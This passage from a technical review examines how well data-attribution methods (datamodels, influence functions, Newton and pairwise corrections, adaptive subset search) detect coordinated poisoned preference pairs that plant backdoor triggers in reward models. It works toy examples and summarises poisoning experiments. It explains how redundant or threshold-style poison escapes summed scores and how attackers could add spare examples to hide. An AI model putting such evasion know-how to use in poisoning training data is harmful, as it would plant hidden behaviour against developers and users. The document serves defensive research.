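This is good evidence for additivity, since the groups were similar or influential examples rather than random ones. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because a correlation would be just as high if every prediction were half the true value. Testing the groups with the largest weights would also miss a coordinated group whose members all have tiny weights. The team removed random groups of up to 2,560 images with zero weight and found a negligible effect, but a random draw from tens of thousands of images is unlikely to include most of a small coordinated group.

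### Interactions as leftover error

To explain what a datamodel captures and what it leaves out, Saunshi and colleagues treat the trained model's output, averaged over the randomness of training, as a function $f(x)$ of the training set. Each entry $x_i$ is $+1$ if example $i$ is present and $-1$ if absent, and each example is present independently with probability $p$. For a large dataset, this is nearly the same as drawing a fixed share of the examples at random.

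Any such function can be written as a sum of terms, one for each set of examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f_S\, \phi_S(x), \qquad \phi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu = 2p - 1$ and $\sigma = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry, and the $\hat f_S$ are Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The coefficient of a single example describes its average effect, and the coefficients of larger sets describe interactions. The terms are uncorrelated, so fitting some of them does not change the coefficients of the rest.

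A linear function has no terms for pairs or larger sets. The best linear fit, without a penalty, therefore matches the average and the single-example coefficients exactly and misses everything else:

$$\theta_i = \frac{2}{\sigma}\, \hat f_{\{i\}}, \qquad \text{mean squared error} = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} \hat f_S^{\,2}$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is also the average change in the output from adding example $i$ to a random subset of the others.

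Suppose an attack needs two poisoned examples, and $f$ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$ all four coefficients equal 1/4, and the best linear function gives each example a weight of 1/2. It predicts −1/4 with neither example, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both. Every prediction is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16, the square of the pair's coefficient.

The error is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, so its terms cannot cancel as positive and negative interactions can in the pairwise indices of game theory. In the attack that needs two of three examples, the Shapley interaction index of every pair is zero. The pairs' Fourier coefficients are also zero at $p = 0.5$, but the coefficient for all three examples together is −1/4, which adds 1/16 to the error. A developer who measures the total error at a suitable sampling fraction can therefore detect that examples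 interact, but not which ones.

### Estimating the error without fitting the datamodel

Noise stability is a way to measure this error with fewer models. Take a random training set $x$ and make a noisy copy $x'$. Each example keeps its status with probability $\rho$; otherwise a new random draw decides whether it is present. The noise stability $h(\rho)$ is the average of $f(x)f(x')$. A term for a set of size $|S|$ survives the noise only in proportion to $\rho^{|S|}$, so

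$$h(\rho) = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\, \hat f_S^{\,2}$$

Interactions fade faster than single-example effects as $\rho$ falls. Dividing $h(\rho)$ by the average of $f(x)^2$ gives the normalised stability $\bar h(\rho)$, which is 1 if the noise changes nothing. Dividing the linear fit's error by the same average gives the normalised residual, and Saunshi and colleagues show that

$$\text{normalised residual} \le \frac{1 - \bar h(\rho)}{1 - \rho^2}$$

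If $\bar h(0.05)$ is 0.95, for example, the normalised residual is at most about 0.05. High stability therefore guarantees a good linear fit, but a good fit is also possible when stability is low. An output that has mean zero and is purely additive in the examples has a stability of only 0.05 at $\rho = 0.05$, yet its residual is zero. To get a better estimate, Saunshi and colleagues measure $h$ at several values of $\rho$, fit a polynomial, and use it to estimate how much of the total comes from single examples and how much from larger sets. The number of models needed depends on the required accuracy, not on the size of the training set.

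The experiment applied the method to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 12,000 models for each of three noise levels. Each model trained on about 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000. The output was again a margin. Almost half the test images had a normalised residual below 0.1. The linear fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

The normalisation probably explains part of that pattern. The average of $f(x)^2$ includes the square of the mean margin, so a large mean makes the normalised residual small. Suppose the margin has a variance of 1 across training sets and half of that comes from interactions. The normalised residual is 0.5 if the mean margin is 0, but only 0.02 if the mean is 5. A backdoor that works reliably would also have a large mean margin on its trigger, so a low normalised residual would be weak evidence that a linear model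 captures its effect. The share of the variance that a linear function explains is a stricter measure.

### A good average fit can miss a whole group

A datamodel's error is an average over random training sets, whereas a developer wants to know what happens when a particular group disappears. Saunshi and colleagues derive a formula for the average drop in the output when someone deletes a group $I$ from a random training set:

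$$\text{average drop} = p \sum_{i \in I} \theta_i \;-\; \sum_{J} (-r)^{|J|}\, \hat f_J, \qquad r = \sqrt{p/(1-p)}$$

The first part is the additive prediction. It includes a factor of $p$ because each group member was present only with probability $p$. The second part corrects for interactions inside the group, with $J$ running over every subset of at least two members. Interactions with outside examples average out. In the attack that needs both of two examples, the additive part is 1/2 and the correction is 1/4. Their difference, 1/4, is correct because a quarter of random training sets contain both examples.

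The correction can be much larger than the fitting error. Its proven upper bound is the square root of the datamodel's mean squared error times $(1-p)^{-|I|/2}$. For 20 examples at $p = 0.5$, the second factor is 1,024, so even a very small average error gives almost no guarantee about a group of that size.

A threshold produces this kind of failure. Saunshi and colleagues consider an output that is 1 if more than half of a special set of examples are present and 0 otherwise. For $p$ above 0.5, their lemma states that the effect of removing a group $A'$ from the special set exceeds the sum of the individual effects by a factor of at least

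$$\frac{\big(2(1-p)\big)^{-|A'|+1}}{|A'|}$$

At $p = 0.9$ the numerator grows fivefold with each extra member. The proof uses an approximation for groups that are a small part of the special set, and the formula overstates the factor for larger groups. For example, if the special set has 20 examples, the output needs at least 11 of them. Removing ten has a group effect of almost exactly 1, but the ten individual effects add up to 0.00032, so their sum is useless for predicting the group effect. The true factor is about 3,100, while the formula gives 195,000.

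The fit in this example still looks excellent. At $p = 0.9$, fewer than 1 in 100,000 random training sets contain too few special examples to reach the threshold. A function that always predicts 1 therefore has a tiny mean squared error, but it predicts that removing the whole group would change nothing.

In the removal experiments on CIFAR-10, effects grew about in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly, and no exponential gaps appeared. Saunshi and colleagues note this and suggest that the choice of target function may be part of the reason.

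### Attack success rate or reward margin

Once a model gives an answer 99% probability, more evidence can hardly raise that probability, and removing one piece of evidence hardly lowers it. The log-odds, $\log\big(f/(1-f)\big)$, has no upper limit. Saunshi and colleagues revisit the threshold example with a smooth threshold, making the probability a sigmoid of the share of special examples present. The log-odds is then exactly linear in that share, so there are no interaction terms and the group effect equals the additive prediction.

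Ilyas and colleagues had chosen a similar scale for practical reasons. More than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were always right or always wrong across all their models, so a datamodel of correctness had no variation to explain for those images. They also compared how four possible outputs varied between repeated training runs on the same data. Only the margin was close to normally distributed, which suits least squares.

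For preference data the corresponding choice is between attack success rate and reward margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward margin is exactly the log-odds that the model prefers one response to the other. Suppose six poisoned pairs each add 1 to the margin of a harmful response over a harmless one when the trigger is present, and raise it from −3 to 3. The choice of target function decides whether the individual effects add up:

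| Target function | Effect of removing one pair | Sum over six pairs | Effect of removing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability of preferring the harmful response | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Attack success (margin above zero) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Attack success on a single prompt is the worst target here because it depends only on the sign of the margin. The success rate over many prompts changes more gradually because their margins cross zero at different points, but it still levels off near 0% and 100%.

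The table assumes that the pairs add equal amounts to the margin, just as the example of Saunshi and colleagues assumes a sigmoid of a linear function. Real training need not work this way. In the earlier toy model, which used squared losses, the trigger bonus was already on the reward scale, yet the nine leave-one-out effects added up to only a ninth of the group effect. With the Bradley–Terry loss for the nine poisoned pairs and the same penalty on large parameters, the bonus is 1.56 with all nine pairs, 1.48 with eight and 0 with none. The leave-one-out effects add up to 0.72, a little under half of the true group effect of 1.56. On the probability scale they add up to 0.11, about a third of the true 0.33. The reward margin is the better target, but the sum still falls short because the pairs are partly redundant.

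A developer who knows the trigger should therefore attribute the reward margin on each test prompt and convert to a success rate only at the end, by counting the predicted margins that are still above zero. The conversion should be checked by retraining, because a small error can put a margin on the wrong side of zero. Ilyas and colleagues had this problem when they looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make a classifier get a test image wrong. They removed the images with the largest weights, retrained, and estimated the number at which the average margin would reach zero. Removing exactly that number flipped only 67% of the test images, but removing 20% more flipped 92%. With this allowance, about half the test images each needed the removal of 250 training images or fewer. Relabelling required far fewer changes than removal, and 35 well-chosen false labels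 were enough for half the test images.

### Choosing the sampling fraction

The sampling fraction can change a poisoned example's weight by several orders of magnitude. *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025), a control-engineering paper, makes the general point that a weight is an average effect over random subsets and so depends on how likely each example is to be included. The threshold game from the last section, in which an attack needs $k$ of its $m$ poisoned examples, shows how large the dependence can be. One poisoned example changes the outcome only if exactly $k-1$ of the other $m-1$ are present. Its weight is the probability of that event:

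$$\theta = \binom{m-1}{k-1}\, p^{\,k-1} (1-p)^{m-k}$$

Suppose the attack needs 10 of 20 examples, so that removing all 20 has a true effect of 1 on attack success. The table gives the weights at the four sampling fractions that Ilyas and colleagues used, and at 0.9.

| Sampling fraction | Weight of each poisoned example | Sum over all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
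| 0.5 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000036 | 0.00007 |
| Average over all fractions | 0.05 | 1 |

At $p = 0.5$ a random training set contains about ten of the poisoned examples, so a single one often decides the outcome. The poisoned examples stand out, but the sum of their weights is 3.5 times too large because the fit extends the steepest part of the curve in both directions. Even here the best linear function explains only about 64% of the variance. At $p = 0.9$ a typical training set contains 18 poisoned examples, and one more or less makes no difference. The ranking is still right in principle, since clean examples have weights of exactly zero, but nobody could measure it. The attack would probably not fail once in 300,000 runs, so the outcome would not vary and every fitted weight would be zero.

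The weight peaks at $p = (k-1)/(m-1)$, roughly the share of the poison that the attack needs. An attacker who adds spare examples moves the peak to a lower $p$. If 20 examples are enough and the attacker inserts 200, the peak is near $p = 0.1$ and the weight at $p = 0.5$ is effectively zero. The peak also becomes narrower as $m$ grows, so a developer who tries only a few sampling fractions is more likely to miss a large group than a small one.

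Ilyas and colleagues reached a related conclusion by simulation. They fitted datamodels to a simple regression on 125 data points whose features varied in frequency, then predicted the effect of removing every point with a given feature. High sampling fractions worked best for rare features and low ones for common features. They attribute this to small subsets sometimes lacking an entire group, which allows the fit to spread the group's effect across its members. Under the threshold formula, the best sampling fraction depends on redundancy as well as group size. When every member of a group is essential, a high fraction is best however large the group is.

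Averaging the weight over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/m$, the Shapley value, whatever the threshold. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that this average equals the Shapley value for any payoff. The two are equal because a uniformly random $p$ makes every subset size equally likely, and the Shapley value also weights all subset sizes equally.

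Lin and colleagues also show why one sampling fraction may not be enough for real poison. They planted 50 images carrying a trigger in CIFAR-10 and trained models on random subsets of many sizes. Removing up to half the data did not weaken the attack. Its effect changed only on subsets containing 10% to 50% of the data, a range nobody could have known in advance. They therefore draw a new sampling fraction $p$ from a grid of values for each run. Using about 12,500 models trained this way, their method found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Weights averaged over such a grid rank the examples but, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the full effect.

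Low sampling fractions also have a drawback, because models trained on less data are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers trained by Ilyas and colleagues were 93% accurate with all the data, 90% with half and 72% with a tenth. A poisoned example that affects the weakest of these may affect the model a developer releases differently. Random sampling also removes clean and poisoned examples at the same rate. If an attack depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, smaller subsets would not weaken it, and even a low $p$ would not separate its members.

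Influence functions measure the slope at the full training set, so they face the same difficulty as a datamodel with $p$ close to 1. Calculating the slope more accurately does not remove this difficulty. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate it exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. When they removed a random 1% of the data, the summed scores had a rank correlation with the true changes in loss of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of two popular approximations were off by orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, and they attribute this to curvature. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in an example's weight, which many standard training procedures do not do.

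Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, removing 1% or 5% of the training examples and retraining 300 models at each rate. For a small GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories, the rank correlation was above 0.99 at both rates. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.91 at 1% and 0.78 at 5%.

Random removals hardly test for coordination. If a dataset contains 20 poisoned examples, removing a random 5% of the data deletes one of them on average. An attack that needs ten to work would fail only if at least 11 were deleted, and the chance of that is below one in a billion. Summed attribution scores could therefore predict the effects of random removals almost perfectly and still wrongly predict that deleting all 20 would have no effect.

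## Retraining studies that compare summed scores with true group effects

A harder test than random removal is to remove similar training examples together, retrain, and compare the change with the sum of their scores. On ordinary data, the sums usually rank such groups in about the right order but underestimate their effects. The error grows as the group contains a larger share of the evidence on a point. For near-copies, which are an easy way to poison preference data, the error can be large enough to make the ranking wrong too.

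### Similar groups in simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, ran this test on logistic regression, a linear classifier with a single best set of parameters. Retraining it on the same data gives the same model, so any gap between predicted and true effects comes from the influence function, not noise. Their five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and they looked for groups that would make the approximation fail. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters, and some contained the examples with the largest influence on one test case.

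The rank correlation between predicted and true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and target function. The predicted effects were mostly too small, often by a lot. The one exception was when the target was the loss on a test example, where underestimation held only for groups whose removal raised the loss. Removing poison should lower the loss on trusted comparisons, so a developer who uses that target can't assume that the sum is a lower bound.

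Koh and colleagues also tested groups that already existed in a dataset. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, and they treated each worker's examples as a group. No worker is known to have planted examples deliberately. The rank correlation between summed scores and true group effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. This is the closest of their tests to an audit of preference annotators, and it suggests that summed scores are a reasonable first screen for ordinary differences between annotators.

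As in the earlier toy model, the sums are too small because the influence function still includes the curvature that the removed examples supplied. A one-step Newton approximation leaves that curvature out. With $H$ now standing for the curvature of the total loss and $H_S$ for the group's part of it, the predicted change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = (H - H_S)^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

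This estimate was close to the true effect on most of the datasets, even where the influence function was far off. It isn't additive, because every group needs its own inverse. For a group of $m$ identical examples, Koh and colleagues show that it reduces to

$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{sum of influence scores}}{1 - m h}$$

Here $h$ is the leverage of one copy, which is roughly how much of the curvature in its own direction comes from that copy. If each copy supplies 4% and there are 20 copies, the denominator is 0.2 and the summed score is one fifth of the true group effect.

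### Twenty identical preference pairs

Suppose a reward model has one weight, $w$, that raises the score of a harmful response when a trigger is present. An attacker submits $m$ identical pairs that all prefer the harmful response, and no clean pair bears on $w$. With the Bradley–Terry loss and a weak penalty on large weights, training minimises

$$m \log(1 + e^{-w}) + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} w^2$$

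Removing all the poisoned pairs returns $w$ to zero, so the true group effect is $w$ itself.

| Identical pairs | Influence score of each | Sum of scores | True group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 2.82 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.81 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 0.0084 | 0.84 | 5.25 |

With 20 pairs, the reward model has already learned the false preference, so each pair has a gradient of only 0.020, and their gradients sum to 0.39. The total curvature is 0.48, of which the pairs supply 0.38 and the penalty 0.10. The influence function divides 0.39 by 0.48, which gives an estimated group effect of 0.81. The Newton step instead divides 0.39 by 0.10, because only the penalty's curvature remains after the pairs are removed, and this gives the true effect of 3.91. The Newton step is exact here because the remaining loss is quadratic.

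The sum of the influence scores barely changes as the attacker adds pairs. At the optimum, the gradient from the pairs balances the gradient from the penalty, and substituting that condition into the influence function gives a total of $w/(1 + w\,\sigma(w))$. This total is below 1 for every positive $w$, regardless of the number of pairs or the penalty strength. Even the 20 exact leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.83.

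As in the toy model, the scores are in the right order if the target depends only on $w$, but a realistic target depends on more than one weight. Suppose the reward margin on a test prompt is the sum of $w$ and two other weights, each learned from a single unusual but honest pair under the same penalty. Each honest pair then scores 0.69, about 17 times as much as a poisoned one. The two honest pairs have a summed score of 1.38, against 0.81 for the 20 poisoned pairs, even though the poisoned pairs have the larger true effect (3.91, against 3.27 for the honest pairs). If the honest pairs came from one supplier and the poisoned pairs from another, a developer relying on the summed scores would investigate the wrong supplier.

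Koh and colleagues built a counterexample of the same kind on synthetic data. They removed copies of single points with very different leverage, which eliminated most of the correlation between the influence function and the Newton estimate. In a second construction, with groups chosen adversarially, the two estimates could have opposite signs. The high correlations on their real datasets therefore depend on properties of those datasets that the results don't explain.

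Identical pairs are an extreme case. If clean pairs also involved $w$, they would still contribute curvature after the removal, and the summed scores would be closer to the true group effect. However, few clean pairs involve a trigger.

### Joint influence and masking

For the simplest regression there is an exact formula for the effect of deleting any group. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, consider a single coefficient $\beta$ fitted by least squares, with inputs $x_i$ and residuals $r_i$ (the gaps between the actual and fitted values). Deleting a set $S$ changes the coefficient by

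$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the removed examples' gradients. The denominator is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, which shrinks as the removed group grows. The ratio for a group is therefore not the sum of its members' individual ratios.

The formula also works with a penalty, whose curvature is added to the denominator. In the earlier toy model of nine poisoned examples and squared losses, each example has $x = 1$ and a residual of 0.1, and the total curvature is 10. Deleting $k$ of them therefore changes the trigger bonus by $0.1k/(10-k)$. Deleting five changes it by only 0.1, and deleting the other four changes it by a further 0.8. A developer who removes half the poison and sees little improvement could easily conclude that the batch was harmless.

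Konrad and Kuschnig distinguish two errors. A set has joint influence if its effect exceeds the sum of its members' exact individual effects, so the sum understates the effect. A training example is masked, in their stricter sense, if it belongs to the most influential set of $k$ examples but at least $k$ examples outside that set rank above it individually, so selecting the top $k$ individually misses it. The nine toy examples have joint influence, but they are masked in this sense only if something else in the data also affects the target.

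They illustrate the difficulty with a line fitted through five points, where the task is to find the three whose deletion changes the slope most. Point A has the largest individual effect, but the best set is the three leftmost points, which do not include A. Each of them matters less than A when deleted alone, but deleting all three makes the fitted line flat. Their residuals push the slope in the same direction and they supply much of the curvature, so deleting them together increases the numerator in the formula for the change in slope and shrinks the denominator. Anyone who deletes A first cannot reach the best set with the two remaining deletions.

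### Three ways to correct the sum

The correction that takes the least computation adjusts each score for the example's own contribution to the curvature. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides the score of example $i$ by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. The rescaled scores are still additive, and for logistic regression they take almost no extra computation. In tests on image, text and audio classification that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data, the rescaled scores were close to the true effects in most cases where the ordinary scores were too small.

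This work also explains part of the correlation that Koh and colleagues found. If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies all their scores by about the same factor and doesn't change their order. On photographs of cats and dogs, the factors varied more. The relationship between predicted and true effect then depended on how the groups were selected, and the ordinary influence function ranked the groups in the wrong order. High rank correlation is therefore not guaranteed, even for a linear classifier on real data.

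Rescaling barely changes the summed score for the 20 identical pairs. Each pair has a leverage of 0.04, so its score rises by about 4% and the sum goes from 0.81 to 0.84. The correction for each pair accounts for the curvature lost by removing that pair, but not the other 19. The accuracy theorem in Rubinstein and Hopkins assumes that different examples overlap little in their gradients and curvature, whereas copies overlap completely. Their poisoning experiment also dealt with single examples. They added one mislabelled image to a training set of trucks and cars and predicted the effect of removing it. Rescaling made the score much more accurate, but they do not expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

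A second approach is to keep more terms of the expansion. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that in linear regression the exact group effect contains the series

$$(I - M_S)^{-1} = I + M_S + M_S^2 + \cdots$$

where the entries of the matrix $M_S$ measure how far the group's members overlap. The influence function keeps only the identity matrix $I$. A second-order method that Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020 also keeps $M_S$, so the estimate includes a contribution from every pair of members. Hu and colleagues regard it as better suited to clusters of similar examples, because the extra term grows with the square of the cluster's size.

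The correction from Basu's team is still only the second term of a series that can converge slowly. For the Newton step on the 20 identical pairs, the series starts 0.81, 0.64, 0.51, with each term 79% of the one before. The first two terms sum to 1.45, well short of 3.91, and it takes 13 terms to get within 5%. Heo and colleagues also point out that a neural network's trained parameters may not respond smoothly when a group's weight changes, which makes a second-order expansion of that response unreliable. Basu's team had already reported worse results on non-linear models, and its correction was unstable in the tests by Heo and colleagues.

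Heo and colleagues instead keep the first-order estimate of how the parameters move and expand the target function to second order. Write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, with $H$ again the curvature of the average loss, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The estimated effect of removing $S$ is

$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

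The first part is the usual sum. The second adds an interaction term for every pair of members, including each member paired with itself. When the target is a loss that curves upwards, this term is positive for two examples that push the model in similar directions and negative for two that push it in opposite directions. In a linear reward model, two preference examples push in similar directions if their differences between preferred and rejected responses point the same way. Flipping the label of one example reverses its difference, which also reverses the sign of the interaction term.

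The removal tests used six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, small networks on clothing images and two regression datasets, and a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, the researchers tested 50 groups on which existing methods were likely to fail. Each group contained a random example and its nearest neighbours by model output, usually 400 examples in total. Ordinary summed scores ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but their rank correlation with the true group effects was near zero in the hardest settings. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by as much as 0.67.

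The later study's results probably differ from the 0.89 or more in Koh and colleagues for two reasons. It used mostly neural networks, and its groups within each test were all the same size and built in the same way. When groups range from 0.25% to 25% of the data, a method can get much of the ranking right simply because bigger groups tend to have bigger effects.

Heo and colleagues then used the same idea to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. From a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks, fine-tuned the model on each selection and measured its performance. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. On grade-school mathematics, the results were 19.4 and 46.8. Adding the pairwise term, which penalises a candidate for resembling examples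 already chosen, raised the average to 66.9 and beat random selection on every task. The two score-based selections used the same gradients and differed only in that term, so this is clear evidence that ignoring redundancy can substantially reduce performance at the scale of a useful language model. However, this experiment tested which examples to add, and the retraining check on removed groups covered only small models.

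None of these experiments included poisoned data, and the gains may well not carry over to it, because the pairwise term corrects for the curvature of the target, whereas the error in the identical-pairs example comes from how the parameters respond to removal. If the target is the reward weight $w$, its second derivative is zero and the correction vanishes. If the target is the loss on a trusted pair that contains the trigger and prefers the harmless response, removing the 20 poisoned pairs lowers it by 3.24. The ordinary sum predicts a fall of 0.793, and adding the pairwise term changes this to 0.787, which is slightly less accurate. A neural reward model has some curvature, so the term would not vanish entirely, but there is little reason to expect it to undo masking.

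### Searching for the group

A developer usually doesn't know which examples belong together, so the common shortcut is to score every example once and remove the $k$ highest-scoring ones. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail to find the most influential group, even in linear regression with exact individual effects.

One cause is what they call amplification. For $c$ identical copies with leverage $h$, the effect of removing all of them is

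$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - c h}$$

times the effect of removing one. The ratio always exceeds $c$ and has no upper limit as $ch$ approaches 1. (For the 20 preference pairs it is about 94.) A cluster with modest individual effects can therefore matter more than the examples at the top of the list. The opposite problem is cancellation. Two examples may each raise the target when removed alone, yet removing both raises it by less than removing just one. Taking the top two from the list then gives a worse result than stopping after the first.

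The choice of target can also make the whole list of influence scores useless. If the target is the total training loss, its gradient is zero at the optimum, so every example scores zero.

An adaptive search partly fixes this problem by removing the top example, refitting the model, scoring the remaining examples again, and repeating. The new scores account for the examples already removed, so the search can avoid a second example that would cancel the first. Hu and colleagues prove that, under cancellation, it finds the most influential pair if that pair includes the most influential single example. In their experiments with a regression model of concrete strength, a waveform classifier and a small neural network for handwritten digits, the adaptive search found groups with larger average effects than one-pass scoring did at every group size they tried.

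If the search were applied to the identical preference pairs, the score of each remaining poisoned pair would rise from 0.04 when 20 are left to 0.15 when five are left and 0.69 for the last. A steady rise as similar examples are removed is a sign of masking. But a search over all the data might not start with these pairs, because at first they rank far below the unusual honest ones. Hu and colleagues confirm that the adaptive method still fails under amplification, because it begins with the example that has the largest individual effect and never puts it back. Removing a hundred examples one at a time also takes a hundred rounds of retraining, and more if the developer averages over random seeds.

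For the single-coefficient regression, Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to avoid both wrong turns and exhaustive search. Checking every set of ten examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Their algorithm gives each example the score

$$s_i = x_i r_i + \eta\, x_i^2$$

and selects the $k$ highest. It then calculates the exact effect of deleting that set, uses the result as the new value of $\eta$, and repeats until the set stops changing. The second term gives credit for the curvature that an example takes away, at a rate that depends on how influential the group is. They prove that the final set is the best possible. On a grid of simulated datasets with up to a million examples it needed three rounds in the median case and never more than six.

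Each round still ranks by individual scores, so one-pass scoring fails because its scores give curvature the wrong weight, not because it uses a ranking. No one has an equivalent for reward models. The proof depends on a ratio available for one regression coefficient, and Konrad and Kuschnig expect non-linear models to need approximations.

In their applications to many benchmark datasets, adaptive search usually came close to the maximum effect but selected different examples from the exact method. The gap between the methods was more serious in a trial of small loans in Mongolia. When the aim was to lower the estimated benefit of the loans, one early choice led the adaptive search to worse selections as the set grew. A nearly maximal effect may be enough for someone auditing an economic result, but a developer who wants to delete poisoned examples needs to identify the right ones.

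Such failures can occur without an attacker. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for them in natural data, in cases where removing a small fraction of the data is enough to change a conclusion. Earlier critics focused on adversarial examples and on removing more than 1% of the data.

### A case where additive scores find the decisive votes

Additive scores work very well on preference data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors submit a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model with one score per chatbot instead of a neural reward model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the chatbots' ranking.

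For two chatbots close together on the leaderboard, the method calculates the influence of every vote on the gap between their scores. It selects the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, then removes them and refits the whole leaderboard to check whether the order has changed. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

Removing two of the 57,477 votes moved the top position from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. The two votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. A newer language model rated both votes as atypical, though they may still have been honest.

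Other leaderboards were harder to change, though the top rank on most still depended on a small number of votes. Changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on a leaderboard for questions about images and 18 of 10,501 on one for web design. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and annotators probably explain the difference.

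Summed scores suit this problem for two reasons that don't apply to a backdoor. First, the leading chatbots had taken part in so many comparisons that removing two votes barely changes the curvature, which leaves little masking to correct. Second, the target is the gap between two chatbots' scores, which is continuous, and which chatbot ranks first is determined only at the refit.

The leaderboard model also still fits the decisive votes poorly after training. Because it has only one number per chatbot, it cannot fit an unexpected defeat without fitting thousands of other votes worse, so the defeat keeps a large gradient and a high attribution score. A reward model that can recognise a trigger can learn 20 false pairs without affecting its fit to the other data, and the gradients of those pairs then fall to almost zero.

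Even on leaderboards, the method can miss a decisive group of votes, because the refit tests only the votes selected by their scores. The refit does rule out false alarms, so Huang and colleagues treat a changed ranking as proof of fragility and an unchanged one as a failure to find it.

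## Poisoning experiments on preference data and how the effect grows with dose

In a poisoning experiment, researchers train one model with poisoned preference pairs and another without them. The difference between the models is the group effect of the poison, which summed attribution scores are meant to predict. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of poison gives a dose-response curve, and its shape shows whether the effects of single examples would add up. In the published experiments, reward models usually respond strongly to the first few hundred poisoned pairs and weakly to the rest. Language models often show almost no effect until the dose passes a threshold.

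### What the shape of the curve implies

Suppose the poisoned examples are interchangeable and $E(m)$ is the effect of $m$ of them. Removing one changes the outcome by $E(m) - E(m-1)$. The sum of all $m$ leave-one-out effects, as a share of the true group effect, is therefore

$$\frac{m\,[E(m) - E(m-1)]}{E(m)} \approx \frac{m\,E'(m)}{E(m)}$$

Economists call the right-hand side an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect for a 1% change in the dose. If the curve is a straight line through zero, the elasticity is 1 and the individual effects add up to the total effect. Where the curve flattens, the elasticity is below 1 because the examples are partly redundant, and the sum of the individual effects is too small. Where the curve rises after a flat start, the elasticity is above 1 because the examples complement one another, and the sum is too large. The elasticity between two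 doses is roughly the log of the ratio of their effects divided by the log of the ratio of the doses.

An average over many targets can hide thresholds. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks on an image classifier, all with 1% poison. Each attack was meant to make the classifier mistake a chosen image for a chosen class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every training run, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. If the prompts in a preference experiment had thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 10% poison, average success would rise in a straight line over that range, and summing the effects of individual examples would predict the average correctly but be wrong for almost every prompt.

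### Reward models respond early and then level off

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker mislabeled pairs whose prompts contained a trigger. The dataset had about 42,500 pairs, and the reward models had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the share of triggered test pairs on which the reward model still ranked the harmless response first.

| Poisoned share | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
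|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

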